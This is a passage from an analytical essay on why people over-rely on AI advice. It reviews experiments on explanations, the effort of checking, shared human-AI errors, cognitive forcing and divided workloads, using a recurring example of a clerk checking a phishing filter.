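Explanations can also make people more confident in their answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments. In the first, 27 participants solved visual puzzles by choosing the picture that completes a pattern. They answered alone, again after seeing the AI's choice, and a third time after seeing either a written explanation or a heatmap. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's choice, then fell to 48.8% after the explanation,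 which was not a significant change. Average confidence on a five-point scale went from 3.66 to 3.61 after the AI's choice, then rose significantly to 3.81 after the explanation.

These accuracy figures seem to come mostly or entirely from 206 puzzles on which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Cohen and colleagues' percentages imply that the AI was right on 108 of those, or 52%, although the accuracy shown to participants was about 76%. Agreeing with the AI more often could therefore hardly have improved the results by itself. People needed to tell good advice from bad, and the explanations did not help them do so. When the AI was wrong, participants were right 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation.

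### The effort of checking

People may also accept wrong advice because checking it does not seem worth the trouble. Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed this account in 2023, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. For the clerk, a check is worthwhile if

chance of an error × chance that the check reveals it × cost of the error > cost of the check

Suppose one label in ten is wrong, a check reveals half of the errors, and each missed error gives the office ten minutes of extra work. A check then saves 0.1 × 0.5 × 600 = 30 seconds on average. It is worth the clerk's time to spend five seconds looking at a highlighted request for a password, but not about 45 seconds working through 32 concepts. If a fluent explanation persuades the clerk that only one label in twenty is wrong, a check seems to save 15 seconds, so a 20-second check no longer looks worthwhile.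 An explanation can therefore reduce checking by making the system look competent, so the two accounts can both be true.

The account predicts that explanations will reduce over-reliance when they make checking much easier than solving the problem from scratch, or when errors have serious consequences. It predicts little benefit when studying the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* reports that research using such a cost-benefit framework found situations in which explanations reduced over-reliance. This is evidence against the idea that explanations always make people less careful.

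Saving time cannot be the only reason people accept an AI's wrong verdicts. In the car experiment, everyone had to look at each car for at least 20 seconds before moving on, so a brief check took no extra time. People still overruled fewer than half of the wrong verdicts. Checking may have felt like too much mental effort, or people may have checked and found nothing wrong.

One experiment suggests that the effect of explanations also depends on which action the model recommends. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a trade press article, describes the study, in which people screened real entries to a global competition for socially useful ideas, run through MIT Solve. Some worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendations, and some saw the recommendations with written explanations. Seeing recommendations made people more likely to agree with the model, and explanations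 increased this further, especially when the model recommended rejecting an idea.

Evaluators may agree more readily with the AI's rejections because rejecting an idea takes less effort. They may have nothing more to do with an idea they reject, but may have to defend the choice to accept one. The article does not establish this explanation. Greater agreement also does not show that the decisions got worse, because there is no definitive record of which ideas are promising. This difference would still matter to applicants, since a good idea that fails the first screening may never get a second reader.

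### Explanations that people can check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets the person verify the answer, and that most explanations do not allow this. If they are right, people given a checkable explanation should both follow more of the right advice and follow less of the wrong advice. The other accounts do not imply this as clearly.

The car explanations appear to have failed this test. They gave reasons for the model's verdict based on photographs and specifications that people could already see, and the researchers point out that the explanations added no evidence about the car itself. The highlighted request for a password in the earlier example would pass the test.

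The best support comes from another experiment by Cohen and colleagues. They gave 80 university students ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, along with advice from ChatGPT-5. They chose the questions so that the advice was right on six and wrong on four. In the table, "Wrong advice corrected" means that the person rejected the AI's answer and found the right one.

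| Display | Right advice followed | Wrong advice corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw the AI's own explanations followed more of its right advice and corrected more of its wrong advice. They were also the only group to beat the AI's score of 60%. A reader can follow a logical argument step by step, and may notice a mistake in it even if they could not have solved the question alone.

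The same researchers found no such benefit on the visual puzzles. They gave 100 students ten puzzles, and the AI was again right on six. Students without the AI got 24.6% right, while the four groups with it got between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them. Students who saw written explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055). Cohen and colleagues suggest that a verbal explanation of a visual pattern is hard to use because the reader has to translate it back into shapes.

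The contrast supports Fok and Weld, but it fits the effort account equally well, because checking a written argument against a written question also takes less effort. The experiments also differed in other ways. The explanations for the puzzles came from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and probabilities may have been less useful on the LSAT questions because ChatGPT-5 often gave wrong answers very high probabilities.

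Several things make the LSAT result less certain than it looks. Each group had only 20 students. The paper prints the same test statistic for accuracy and for corrected errors, so at least one is probably wrong. The expert explanations, taken from Bansal and colleagues, helped much less, although they covered the same questions and should have been just as easy to check. A 2025 experiment by Bo and colleagues was also less encouraging. According to Marusich and colleagues, help from a language model raised people's accuracy on LSAT questions by 10%, but they still scored 4% below the model alone.

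### Shared errors

Sometimes people and the AI get the same cases wrong, so neither better explanations nor more careful users could improve the result much. Suppose the clerk and the filter each classify eight out of ten emails correctly. If they get different emails wrong, at least one of them is right about each email, and the ideal clerk from the first section can score ten. If they get the same two emails wrong, the ideal clerk can score only eight. Zhang and colleagues offered this as the reason accurate confidence scores did not improve decisions about incomes.

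On this account, people and AI should do best together when their strengths differ. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong that kept the design and the AI's accuracy (73%) the same across different tasks. On photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. For the advice to help that much, people and the AI must often have been wrong about different birds. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which is still below the AI's own 73%.

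This pattern recurs across the meta-analysis. Where people were better than the AI, people and AI together did better than either alone (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Another possible explanation, from Vaccaro and colleagues, is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer.

Average accuracy does not show how much better people could have done on the hotel reviews. If the errors of people and the AI were independent, at least one of them would be right about 1 − 0.45 × 0.27 = 88% of the reviews, and people who reached 69% would have missed many chances to pick the right answer. If the errors overlapped as much as possible, at least one would be right about only 73% of the reviews, and 69% would be close to the best possible result. To tell which case applies, researchers would have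 to report how often people and the AI were wrong about the same review.

Shared errors can explain why accuracy does not improve, but not why explanations make people agree more. They also make it harder to attribute low accuracy to human bias. Berger and colleagues cite Hullman and colleagues' argument that many experiments give participants too little information to identify the right answer, so even an ideally rational person would fail. Low accuracy in such an experiment is weak evidence that people used the advice badly.

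### Deciding before seeing the advice

The simplest remedy is to ask people for their own answer before showing them the model's. They can then compare the two, and in the apartment experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues this helped them correct the model's mistakes. The process takes longer, because people decide every case twice.

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer can make people hold on to wrong answers. In the first puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, participants who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident in their own and 35.9% of the time when they were most confident. Switching less when confident is sensible if confident people are usually right. Otherwise, a clerk who has already written "legitimate" may defend that answer against a correct warning.

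Every participant in that experiment had followed the remedy, answering alone before seeing the AI's choice, and the explanations still made people more confident without making them more accurate.

### Forced engagement

A designer can also use cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept the advice, for example by delaying it or showing it only on request. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) as showing that these measures reduce over-reliance but require more effort. The reduction fits the effort account, because accepting an answer without thought no longer saves as much work.

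The time lost to a delay depends on how many cases a person handles. A delay of 20 seconds on each of 200 emails would take up 67 minutes of the clerk's day. Someone who decides on three loan applications would hardly notice it. An office could impose the delay only on emails with low confidence scores, but then the delay would not protect the clerk from the filter's high-confidence mistakes.

People who are made to spend time on an explanation may still not question it. Marusich and colleagues displayed their texts gradually to encourage reading, but accuracy did not improve. When a display only invites people to engage, they may not do so. In the experiments by Bogani and colleagues, over a third of the people who could edit concepts never did.

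Bo and colleagues also tested several ways to make people rely on language models more appropriately. According to Marusich and colleagues' summary, a permanent on-screen warning tended to help, while other measures reduced over-reliance but made people take longer to decide.

### Evidence without a recommendation

A more radical design leaves out the AI's answer and shows evidence for and against each option. For our email, the clerk might see "demands a reply today" under phishing and "sender's address matches the office's web host" under legitimate. The idea draws on work by Miller. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports his argument that explanations should give people evidence to weigh instead of defending a conclusion the system has already reached. Because the clerk doesn't see the AI's answer, they can't simply agree with it and have to form a judgement.

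This removes the benefit of accurate advice along with the danger of wrong advice. Lai and Tan's participants gained little from highlighted words when they weren't shown the model's label, although a display that sorted the words by the answer they supported might help more. The clerk would still have to read both lists for every email, including the many that the filter could have labelled correctly on its own.

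Arguments on both sides may also discourage people from checking elsewhere, as the diagram did in the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues. That display included the AI's answer, so the effect might disappear if the answer were left out.

A less drastic version keeps the recommendation but has people state their opinion on each aspect of a case and then discuss the points where they and the system differ. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites an experiment in which this led to more appropriate reliance than ordinary explanations. This approach takes even longer than deciding first, because people give several opinions for each case.

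### Dividing the cases

Some designs avoid the problem by not asking people to judge every piece of advice. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate the answers in their second puzzle experiment would have been if a program had accepted the AI's answer whenever the AI's first choice was much more probable than its second, and kept the person's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the people whose answers they used. Because they calculated this afterwards from existing answers, a new experiment might show a smaller gain.

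Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues that divided the work in advance. For each image, a model estimated whether it or a person was more likely to be right, and assigned the image accordingly. The combination scored 84%, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. The meta-analysis contains only four results from designs with a fixed division of labour. Their average is positive (g = 0.22), but the interval from −0.42 to 0.87 is too wide to show that such designs generally work.

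Dividing the cases between the AI and a person depends on good confidence scores, and it prevents the person from catching mistakes the AI makes with high confidence. If the filter scored the web host's legitimate notice at 92% and deleted it automatically, the clerk who knew about the trial account would never see it.
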